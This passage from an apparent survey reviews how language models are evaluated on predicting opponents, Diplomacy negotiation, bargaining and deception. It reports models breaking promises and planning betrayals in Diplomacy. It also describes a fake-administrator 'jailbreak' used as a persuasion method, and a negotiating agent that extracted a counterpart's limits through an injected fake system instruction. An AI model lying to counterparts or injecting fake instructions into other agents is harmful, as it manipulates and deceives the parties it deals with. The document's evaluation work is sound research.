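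Opponents that learn are a harder test, and the evidence from them is less favourable. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a hide-and-seek game with two options. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same option and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the model picks each option. A more sophisticated one assumes that the model is also estimating, and tries to anticipate the choice that the model will make as a result.

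Because these opponents are programs, the evaluator knows the exact probability $q_t$ that the opponent will choose option 1 in round t. A forecast $\hat{q}_t$ can then be graded against the probability itself instead of against one chance outcome:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{q}_t - q_t)^2$$

The same probability also determines regret. Suppose the model is the seeker and the opponent will choose option 1 with probability 0.6. Option 1 earns the model 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average and option 2 earns −0.2, so choosing option 2 gives a regret of 0.4 points.

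These measures can rank models differently. A model that forecasts 0.95 is far off but correctly picks option 1, while one that forecasts 0.45 is much closer but picks option 2 and loses 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues therefore warn that a model's winnings may improve while its forecasts stay inaccurate. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on records of play, it went from losing 13.5 points per 50-round match as seeker to winning 2.3. A second version, trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing, also improved in both roles, but its reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than answering 0.5 every time.

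They also ran a version of the test in which the model is told what the opponent expects it to do. GPT-5.4 read records of ten-round matches and had to choose a move at 54 points. Using its own estimate of the opponent's expectation, it picked the better option 36 times, where chance would average 27. When given the actual expectation, it picked the better option 52 times. In a separate test, it received the opponent's exact rules and calculated the next move's probability almost perfectly at 96% of the decision points. GPT-5.4 can evidently do the arithmetic and act on good information, but it has trouble working out from the record what a learning opponent expects.

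This is nearly the opposite of LLAMA-2's problem, but the contrast has limits. Acting on a known expectation takes only one easy step. For example, a hider who expects you at option 1 will go to option 2. Ten rounds also provide little evidence about an opponent. A small predictor did better with the same records, so they held more information than GPT-5.4 used, but that predictor had been trained for the task. Several stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4, and how well they predict an opponent that learns is an open question.

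### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

A model that adapts well to the opponents in a test may still be easy for other opponents to exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built around this problem. Its pool consists of 43 programs, most of them from a competition held around 2000, and each match lasts 1,000 rounds. Some programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and one that plays the digits of pi, while others try to predict their opponents.

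A player's *population return* is its average score per match against a program drawn at random from the pool. Exploitability is usually too expensive to compute exactly, so Lanctot and colleagues use the player's loss to the most damaging program in the pool. The combined score is one minus the other:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \text{return}(\pi) - \max_{b \in P} \text{loss}(\pi, b)$$

where π is the player being tested and P is the pool. A selection of the results:

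| Player | Average return per match | Loss to the worst program in the pool | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Best agent trained against the pool | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Phasenbott, another competition entry | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
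| Each move a third of the time | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

(The equal mix can't really be exploited. Its 9.3 comes from taking the largest of 43 noisy averages.)

To do well against such a varied pool, a player has to base its moves on what the opponent has done, and an opponent who works out the player's rule can exploit it. For example, the opponent can play rock ten times to draw out paper and then switch to scissors.

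In Lanctot and colleagues' tests, a learning algorithm that tracked more of the past play won more points but also became easier to exploit. The algorithm adjusts its mix of moves according to how well each has scored so far. With a single running tally, it won 63 points a match and lost at most 22 to any program. With a separate tally for each possible outcome of the previous round, it won 168 and lost at most 48. Separate tallies for the last two rounds raised its winnings only to 174, while its worst loss doubled to 100.

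Similarly, Phasenbott has a higher return than Chinchilla but a lower combined score, because one program in the pool wins 112 points a match against it.

The two competition winners exploited some opponents while losing almost nothing to the rest of the pool. Iocaine Powder runs several predictors at once. For each one, it considers beating the predicted move, then beating an opponent who expects that, and so on for a few more steps. It plays whichever of these strategies would have scored highest so far. If an opponent starts to outguess one strategy, that strategy's score falls and the program switches to another.

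However, a low loss within the pool is only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents to beat each program, they found that the most damaging opponent already in the pool had caused, on average, about 75% of the loss that the new opponents could cause. A pool of weak or similar opponents would cause a smaller share of that loss.

The harness chose every move for Chinchilla by taking the opponent's move that the model considered most likely and playing whatever beat it. The score therefore measures only how useful the model's predictions are, which is the third quantity from Riemer and colleagues' experiment, measured in real play. A model that predicts well but ignores its predictions when choosing moves would still score well on this benchmark, because the harness does the adapting for it.

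The pool can also test whether adaptation carries over to opponents an agent has not trained against. An agent trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points a match, but when Lanctot and colleagues trained the agent on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, it won 120 to 130. Much of the apparent adaptation was familiarity with particular opponents. Xie and colleagues had a similar result in hide-and-seek. One model they trained with reinforcement learning won 38 points out of 50 as seeker against a program that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing, but it lost 17.5 points as hider against GPT-5.4.

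### Reading a partner's hints

A player predicts a partner in order to communicate with them. The partner wants to be understood, and the player has to work out what they mean and choose signals they will read correctly. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game to test this.

Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each matching word, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve each guess the code. Eve doesn't know the secret words, but she sees every hint and, after each turn, the correct code. Eve wins if she guesses two codes correctly or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns.

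Alice's hints must be clear enough for Bob but too obscure for Eve, so she has to consider what each of them knows. Bob does best if he considers what Alice thinks Eve will think. Suppose "lightning" and "Zeus" were earlier hints for "thunder", and Alice's next hint is "rumble", which fits both "thunder" and "plane". Bob should lean towards "plane", because Eve would immediately connect "rumble" with the earlier hints, so a careful Alice would have avoided it for "thunder".

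Lupu and colleagues designed the benchmark to be easy in every other respect. It requires no arithmetic, spatial reasoning or object tracking, and the record of a game stays short. Playing well depends mostly on word associations, and language models learn many of these. A failure is therefore more likely to come from poor social modelling than it would be in Diplomacy, where a model may lose track of the board. The benchmark counts Bob's wrong guesses and Eve's correct ones separately, which shows whether Alice's hints were too obscure or too obvious.

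To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two humans played against a model in the role of Eve. They then replayed the games with the same human hints but a different player as Bob. Two wrong guesses end a game, so Bob can make at most 20 wrong guesses in ten games.

| Bob | Wrong guesses in ten games | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| The original human partners | 11 | 40% |
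| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% |
| Word2Vec, a program that compares word meanings | 20 | 0% |

Only Claude 3.7 came close to the human partners. Ten games is a small sample, and replaying them puts the models at a disadvantage because human partners adjust to each other. If Alice sees Bob miss a musical reference, she will try something else next time. In the replays, Alice's hints had been adjusted to the original Bob and didn't change when the model made mistakes.

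Word2Vec shows that success between copies can be misleading. When the same word-comparison program plays both Alice and Bob, the pair can coordinate almost perfectly even with very obscure hints. When its partner is a program that learned word associations from different text, most games with such hints end in misunderstanding. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire" for one program but isn't in the first thousand for the other. Lupu and colleagues found that the language models they tested had no such advantage when playing with copies of themselves.

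They also tested whether models could track other players' beliefs by asking the model playing Alice, after it gave its hints, to predict Eve's guess. Most models predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so only about half the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. The models apparently could not separate the information they had from the information Eve had. They also failed to adapt, because a player who expected Eve to guess the code should have given different hints.

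A second experiment was based on a test for children, in which a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils, and has to say what they had thought was inside. Lupu and colleagues asked a model playing Eve to guess the secret words, revealed the words, and asked what it had guessed before. Most models' answers reflected that they couldn't have known the secret words, but none reproduced its earlier guess more than 10% of the time. That low rate may have more to do with consistency than with understanding beliefs, since the model has to produce the same four words twice.

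Llama 3.1-70B did better on these questions than the newer Claude 3.7 and o1. The ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the finding that reasoning models do worse than older ones. Claude 3.7 and o1 are now old too, so the finding doesn't describe current models, but it is a reason to run the test on them.

Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, has no eavesdropper, but a hint may only name a colour or a number, and the team has few hints. The choice of hint therefore carries information beyond its literal content. If a partner uses a hint to point out a single card, they probably mean that the card is worth playing now. A player who takes the hint only as a fact about the card's colour or number will miss this.

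Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring prediction in Hanabi by asking players what they believe their own cards are, and adaptation by the team's final score. An evaluator could also compare those beliefs with what the hints logically imply. If a model is right more often than those implications alone would allow, it must have learned something from the partner's choice of hint. An evaluator can't tell from a low team score, like those in *SPIN-Bench*, whether the model missed the partner's meaning or understood it and then played the wrong card. Hanabi also requires players to keep careful track of which cards remain, a demand Decrypto was designed to avoid.

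### Running the measurement

These experiments suggest a procedure for the simplest case, a repeated game against programs.

1. **Choose opponents whose strategies are known.** Include some with a fixed move, some with a pattern, some that react to the model and some that learn. Check that no single strategy does well against them all, and keep a few opponents back from any training or prompt-writing. Give the moves neutral names, so that the model can't rely on what it has read about rock-paper-scissors.

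2. **Play the matches without asking for predictions, and record every move.** This gives the model's natural play. Include simple players for comparison: one that chooses at random and one that counts the opponent's past moves.

3. **Ask for predictions separately.** One way is to stop the recorded matches at each round and ask the model what comes next, preferably as a probability. Another is to play new matches in which the model predicts before it moves. The new matches can't replace the original ones because the question may alter the play. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to describe its opponent and predict the next move before choosing, it gained 9 points per 50-round match as hider. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, lost about 30 points against one of the simple programs when asked for similar steps.

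4. **Compute the three quantities for each opponent.** These are the prediction error, the regret, and the regret the model would have had by acting on its predictions. The best possible result depends on the opponent. If an opponent plays rock 80% of the time and each of the other moves 10%, no predictor can expect to be right more than 80% of the time, and the best response, paper, earns 0.7 a round instead of 1.

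5. **Estimate the uncertainty from whole matches.** Rounds within a match depend on one another, so 20 matches of 50 rounds contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent rounds. Xie and colleagues resample complete matches to get their margins of error.

Some evaluators may prefer to infer a model's expectations from its moves rather than ask the model about them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits several formulas to the choices of people and models. One describes a player who repeats whatever has worked, another a player who tracks how often the opponent picks each action, and a third a player who also estimates what the opponent expects. The best-fitting formula suggests how the player adapts, although different ways of thinking can produce the same moves.

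The three quantities are most useful together:

| Prediction error | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The model predicts and adapts, provided that its play differs between opponents |
| Low | Low | High | It predicts but doesn't use its predictions, like LLAMA-2 |
| High | High | Low | It plays well for reasons that its stated predictions don't capture, like the DeepSeek model against one-move opponents |
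| High | Low | Low | Its forecasts are inaccurate but usually point to the right move |
| High | High | High | It hasn't worked out the opponent, or hasn't understood the game |

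## Measuring negotiation, promises and alliances

A negotiator tries to change an opponent's plans as well as predict them, using offers, arguments and promises. Evaluators study this mostly in Diplomacy and in bargaining games. Diplomacy players form real alliances and betray each other, but doing well also requires skill at moving armies. Bargaining games don't require that skill, and an evaluator who knows both sides' valuations can calculate exactly what each deal is worth.

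### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, players first exchange private messages, then all issue their orders simultaneously, one for each army or fleet. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including one that belongs to someone else. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, and players spend much of the negotiation asking for it. Agreements aren't binding, so a player who promised support can attack the ally instead, and the ally learns of it only when the orders are revealed. Players call the messages *press*. "Full press" games allow them and "no press" games forbid them.

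### How Cicero joined talk to planning

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero became the first AI to reach human level in full-press Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues built it from a planner that chose the moves and a language model that wrote the messages. They trained the language model on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages.

The planner first predicted what every other player would do. It assumed that player i picks the strategy $\pi_i$ that maximises

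$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected gain, given the other players' strategies $\pi_{-i}$. The term $\tau_i$ is how people usually play in that position after exchanging the same messages, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. When λ is large, the planner predicts that players will act as people usually do after such messages, and when λ is small, it predicts that they will follow their own interests whatever they have said. Cicero therefore only had to estimate whether a message's sender would gain by doing something else, without having to determine whether the message was a lie.

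Next, the planner chose Cicero's best moves given these predictions. It passed the language model the intended moves for Cicero and for the recipient, and the model wrote a message consistent with them. Filters removed messages that contradicted the plan or revealed too much of it. Cicero repeated the process whenever it sent or received a message.

In one position, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. In one version, England agreed, and Cicero predicted with 85% confidence that the English fleet would withdraw, and withdrew its own. In a second, England replied that it couldn't trust France, and Cicero predicted an attack and kept its defences in place. In a third, England agreed on condition that France empty two provinces, and Cicero kept its armies where they were because leaving would have exposed it.

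Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Nobody told the opponents during a game that they were facing a program, and none of their in-game messages suggested they had noticed.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

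The league result doesn't show how much the messages contributed, since a player with excellent tactics might win without saying anything useful. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of messages and tactics in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

The first experiment consisted of 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games the three wrote freely, in another third only messages about moves got through, and in the rest the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The better of the two real-message conditions gave the three copies only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia made a larger difference, at 2.8 supply centres.

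This is good evidence that Cicero didn't need conversation to play well, but weaker evidence about the value of conversation in general. The copies shared a planner, so each could predict the others fairly well without being told anything.

The researchers then ran 24 games that mixed Cicero with human players, and Cicero won 20. To measure persuasion, they asked each person to enter planned orders before the talking began, and they read Cicero's plans from its planner. Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden. England has persuaded Germany if

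$$a \in F_{\text{Germany}} \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin P_{\text{Germany}}$$

where a is the suggested move, P is the set of orders Germany planned beforehand and F is the set it finally gave. If Germany says it will go to Sweden and the move is missing from its final orders, that is a broken commitment. Software translated the messages into moves so that the researchers could apply these definitions to thousands of them.

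| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that its strength lay more in strategy than in communication. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributes this strength to the amount of Diplomacy Cicero had been exposed to, which enabled it to choose the right moves.

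The persuasion figures are confounded, though, because these players knew that a program was taking part, unlike those in the 2022 league, and by the end of a game they were good at identifying it. They also trusted it less, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. Some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from Cicero. Its low success rate could therefore reflect its reputation as well as its arguments, and an evaluator who wants to measure the arguments should hide which players are programs.

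The definition of persuasion also leaves some doubt about what caused a move. Germany may have moved to Sweden because of something Russia said, or because it reconsidered. A successful suggestion may not have been useful either, since the measure doesn't account for whether England gained from it.

### Playing with and without messages

The simplest way to study an ordinary language model's moves apart from its messages is to have it play the same game with and without messages, since it has no separate planner to examine. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) does this with a harness that lets general-purpose models play without special training. Each tested model played France 20 times against six copies of a small open model, Devstral-Small. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study matters today mainly for its method.

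The study's two best models were OpenAI's o3 and the open model Kimi-K2. On the overall score, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when messages were forbidden (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 when they were allowed (p = 0.79). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good, so chance would rarely produce the first gap but could easily produce the second.

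Duffy and colleagues noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as it grew. They suggest that these good relations limited its gains, because o3 tended not to take territory from allies.

That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The lead shrank by 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two leads, so the standard error of the change is about √(1.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.7 points, which is larger than the change itself. One significant result and one insignificant result don't establish a significant difference between them. Showing that talking narrowed o3's lead would take many more games.

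Even a clear change in results when messages are forbidden would need careful interpretation, because the ban removes the tested model's proposals and also everything the other players say to it and to one another. The ban also shortens the text the model has to read, which may improve its tactics. Players can still cooperate without messages by supporting a neighbour's unit and hoping that the neighbour responds. Talking can't raise every player's score at once, because one player's supply centre is another's loss. If all seven players negotiate equally well, their average results may therefore be the same with and without messages.

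Other comparisons answer narrower questions:

| Comparison | What a difference in the model's score reflects |
|---|---|
| Everyone can talk, or nobody can | All effects of conversation together, including alliances among the other players |
| Everyone can talk, or everyone except the tested model | What the model gains or loses by joining a conversation that goes on anyway |
| The model's own messages, or random messages from old games | The content of its messages, with the amount of text about the same |
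| All messages, or only those about moves | Everything besides concrete plans, such as reassurance, gossip and flattery |

In *SPIN-Bench*, o1 did worse when players could negotiate, but the experiments let either all players talk or none. Stopping only o1 from sending messages would have helped to show whether its own messages caused the drop.

### Measuring alliances

An evaluator can also ask the players about their alliances. After each round of negotiation, the harness has every model rate its relationship with each other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Other players usually rate a model lower as its army grows, which would make a weak model seem better at diplomacy than it is. Duffy and colleagues therefore compare models at equal army sizes.

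Comparing the ratings that two players give each other shows whether a model can tell which players are friendly to it. In Duffy, Paech and colleagues' 2025 preprint of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other side's rating 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other side did, for example by rating a power as an enemy when that power rated it as neutral. Llama 4 Maverick rated about as many of its relationships higher than the other side did, which is risky because a player may leave its border with a supposed friend undefended. However, agreement is easy early in the game, when most players rate each other as neutral. A fairer test would count only the relationships that at least one side rates as friendly or hostile.

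The preprint also describes two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. As France, facing Devstral-Small as Italy, it demanded that Italy withdraw its armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded. As Turkey, facing o3 as Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended the city. Russia then took more. When Kimi-K2 was about to lose its last fleet, it thanked Russia and passed on intelligence about Italy.

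Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents and adapts to them. But the two games also differed in position, since France was strong and Turkey was under attack. A model that bullies when strong and yields under pressure would behave this way without considering who its opponent was. Replaying the Turkish position with Devstral-Small as Russia would help distinguish between these explanations.

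### Testing methods of persuasion

Duffy and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on persuasion by replaying a single position. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation period to change their minds. The instructions told it which of six methods to use: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak" (a fake administrator's command to obey). Three models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method, and the small model Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

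The jailbreak worked 31% of the time and lying worked 11% of the time. Apologies also did markedly better than reason, empathy or fairness, whose success rates were indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded without the jailbreak.

Since three of the methods had hardly any effect, the powers evidently didn't become friendlier on their own, and the messages probably caused the other methods' successes. But those methods succeeded against Mistral-Small, and another model might be persuaded by reasoning and recognise a lie. The measure is also weak, because a power that changes its rating from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may still attack. An evaluator should therefore check the power's next orders as well, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did.

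The jailbreak moved ratings more than twice as far as the other methods, but it works by exploiting how a language model handles instructions. A model that wins allies with fake commands hasn't shown that it understands what those allies want. Evaluators interested in social modelling should count these successes separately.

### Promises kept and broken

To track promises, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. One copy read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several, it selected the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders and judged whether France had kept it. Over eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

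| Model | Neutrality broken | Defence broken | Joint attack broken | Support broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini mainly because it was much more likely to attack a power it had promised to leave alone or protect. The overall rate also depends partly on what a model promises. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, a type that every model usually broke, while Gemini most often promised to stay neutral. This difference explains only a little of the gap. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and broken each type at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48%.

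All four models broke promises to attack or give support more often than other promises. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understand the strategic downside of keeping a promise, because they keep the promises that restrict them least. But the pattern may also reflect how hard each promise is to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many of the models, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a player has to write a correct order naming the right units and provinces. In the benchmark games, the rules engine rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, so some promises may have been counted as broken because a model wrote its order incorrectly.

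The judge's definition of a promise was also broad. Its instructions, printed in the preprint, count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises, along with conditional offers. If France says "Let's attack Germany" and the recipient refuses, most people wouldn't say France broke its word by not attacking. France also hasn't betrayed anyone if it offered support on a condition that the other side didn't meet.

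As a check, Duffy and colleagues had three judges label the same 50 messages. The judges agreed on 84%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, meaning they achieved half of the possible improvement over the roughly 68% agreement expected by chance. All three were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so some of their agreement could come from shared misreadings. Human labels on a sample would test that.

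Wongkamjan and colleagues compared their detector with human labels, and only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real. This is a serious problem because the difference between people and Cicero rests on a few dozen cases. Their rates of around 1% also can't be compared with the 35 to 51% that Duffy and colleagues later reported, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, including small talk, while Duffy and colleagues divided by promises alone.

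Even a perfect judge of orders couldn't tell whether a broken promise was a lie. Germany might promise to move to Sweden while planning to attack Norway. It might mean the promise but change its mind when France threatens Denmark. Or it might intend to move to Sweden and get the order wrong. Wongkamjan and colleagues count the second case as deception too, since the ally is left with a false belief, but a change of mind is different evidence about the player than a planned lie.

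To separate these cases, an evaluator needs a record of what the player was planning. People in the Cicero games marked their own lies as they sent them. For language models, the harness already collects something similar: at the end of each negotiation, a model writes a private summary that states what it has agreed to and whether it intends to follow through. Taking such a note when the model makes the promise, and another just before it gives orders, would allow a finer classification:

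| Plan when promising | Plan before ordering | Orders | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it | Break it | Broken | A lie |
| Keep it | Break it | Broken | A change of plan, which the ally may or may not have heard about |
| Keep it | Keep it | Broken | A mistake |
| Break it | Keep it | Kept | A lie that the player didn't carry through |

A count of broken promises never includes the last row. The timing of the notes also matters. When Kimi-K2 invaded Italy in spring 1908, its private diary described how the attack would disrupt Italian defences. But it had made its demands in autumn 1906, and the entry doesn't show whether it had planned the betrayal from the start. Private notes are also imperfect evidence of a model's reasons, just as a model's stated predictions in rock-paper-scissors didn't always match its play.

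### Scoring a bargain

Bargaining games avoid many of these problems because the evaluator sets each side's values and keeps them private from the other side. Suppose an employer and a job candidate have to settle pay and location. Fully winning on pay is worth 70 points to the employer and 30 to the candidate, while fully winning on location is worth 30 to the employer and 70 to the candidate. They can also split an issue. If they fail to agree, each has an alternative worth 20 points.

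Write $u_i$ for what a deal is worth to side i and $r_i$ for the value of its alternative. Its own gain is $u_i - r_i$, and the joint gain is the sum over both sides. The best possible joint gain is the *surplus* available, and a deal can be scored by how much of it the two sides realise:

$$\text{share of surplus realised} = \frac{(u_1 - r_1) + (u_2 - r_2)}{\max_{\text{deals}}\,[(u_1 - r_1) + (u_2 - r_2)]}$$

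The best deal here gives each issue to the side that values it more, so each side gets 70 points, or 140 in total. Their alternatives to a deal add up to 40, so the surplus is 100.

| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Candidate's gain | Joint gain | Surplus realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 60% |
| Location to candidate, pay to employer | 70 | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
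| Location to candidate, pay split evenly | 85 | 35 | 65 | 80 | 80% |
| Pay to candidate, location to employer | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20% |

Splitting everything evenly wastes 40 points, even though it looks fair. Both sides do better when each gives way on the issue it cares less about, which negotiation researchers call *logrolling*. A score that records only who came out ahead, like the ten-game Kaggle rating, would count the second and third rows equally, as draws.

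The candidate does best in the fourth row, although the joint gain is lower than in the third. The deal is still *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other deal would help the employer without hurting the candidate. The even split isn't, because another deal would be better for both sides. An evaluator needs to report own gain, joint gain and Pareto efficiency together to distinguish a tough negotiator from a careless one.

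Adding up the two sides' points also assumes that a point is worth the same to both. This is easy to ensure when the points are money. Otherwise, the designer can fix the scale, as in Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, where models divide a pool of books, hats and balls worth exactly 10 points in total to each side. The two sides value individual items differently, so some other division is almost always better than an even split.

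The result still depends on both negotiators. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business school negotiation cases, presents this as an advantage because stronger counterparts make the test harder, so models are less likely to reach the maximum score than on a fixed set of questions. But a model's gains are hard to interpret unless we know whom it faced, since a generous counterpart raises them and a poor one may miss a trade that would benefit both sides.

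### Inferring what the other side wants

The candidate isn't told that the employer cares mostly about pay, but it can get clues from the offers. Suppose the employer opens by conceding location and holding firm on pay. An employer who values pay more might open this way 80% of the time, and one who values location more only 20%. If the candidate first thought both types equally likely, it should now be 80% sure that pay matters more to the employer. A second offer like this would raise that to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%, if it is independent evidence.

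To measure this ability, the evaluator can ask the model after each offer how the other side divides 100 points among the issues, and average the errors:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\hat{w}_k - w_k|$$

where K is the number of issues, $w_k$ is the true weight of issue k and $\hat{w}_k$ is the model's estimate. A candidate who guesses 60 for pay and 40 for location is off by 10 points. One who always answers 50 and 50 is off by 20, which gives a baseline. As with predictions in repeated games, the evaluator should then check whether the model's next offer makes use of its estimate. A candidate who knows that the employer wants pay but keeps proposing to split everything hasn't adapted.

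A good deal alone doesn't prove that the model inferred anything. In the example, a candidate could simply assume that the other side's priorities are the reverse of its own, propose the trade at once and get full marks. Some scenarios should therefore have both sides care most about the same issue. The candidate may also have just asked, and the employer may have answered honestly. Or the employer may be bluffing, pretending to care about location so that it can "concede" on that issue in exchange for a lower salary. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a comparison of people, language models and Bayesian programs in multiplayer bargaining, which also found that similar outcomes can come from quite different processes.

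### The MIT negotiation competition

In the largest test of AI bargaining so far, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) compared prompts that 278 participants wrote for negotiating agents. The agents met in 180,098 negotiations across three scenarios. In one, they haggled over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss once they agree. The other two, a rental contract and a job contract, left room for logrolling, in which each side gives way on issues that matter less to it in return for gains on issues that matter more. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the pair created, the other agent's satisfaction, and the number of turns.

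GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth and dominance. Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points and created more value. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points and did not create more value. Dominant agents reached deals less often but got better terms when they did.

For example, a hypothetical warm agent that agrees in 95% of its negotiations and gains 60 points each time averages 57 points, counting failed negotiations as zero. A dominant agent that gains 75 points but agrees only 70% of the time averages 52.5. An evaluator who drops the failed negotiations would wrongly rank the dominant agent higher. The deal rate alone is also a poor measure, because an agent can raise it by accepting offers worse than what it would get without a deal.

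A dominant agent's good terms in completed deals may also partly reflect who agreed to its demands, since those counterparts may have been unusually soft. The organisers did not assign warmth at random either, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best terms. It did well at reaching deals, securing gains for itself and satisfying the other side, so an agent can combine warmth with hard bargaining.

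The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned through its role, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent with the most points in the multi-issue scenarios prepared this way, considered what the other side probably wanted, and hid its reasoning from them. It was also in the 99th percentile for value created. This fits the idea that thinking about the counterpart's preferences helps, but the prompt changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the competition which of them helped.

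Another agent, "Inject+Voss", learned the other side's limits by asking for them in a fake system instruction. The instruction told its counterpart to list its opening, middle and final offers, assuring it that nobody else would see them. The agent then pressed for the terms this revealed. It was among the best at claiming value and in the bottom 12% for the counterpart's satisfaction. If the evaluator scored only the agent's own gain, it would look like an excellent judge of what others will accept. To find out whether an agent can infer those limits from offers, the evaluator has to block such messages or read the transcripts.

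## Measuring deception and its detection in hidden-role games

In a *hidden-role game*, some players must deceive others to win, whereas a negotiator may do just as well by being honest as by bluffing about what it wants. A small informed team hides among an uninformed majority, which tries to identify them by talking and voting. Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower all work this way. The software records each player's team, so evaluators can measure exactly how often players catch the liars, an advantage that *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) points out for Avalon.

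### How a game runs

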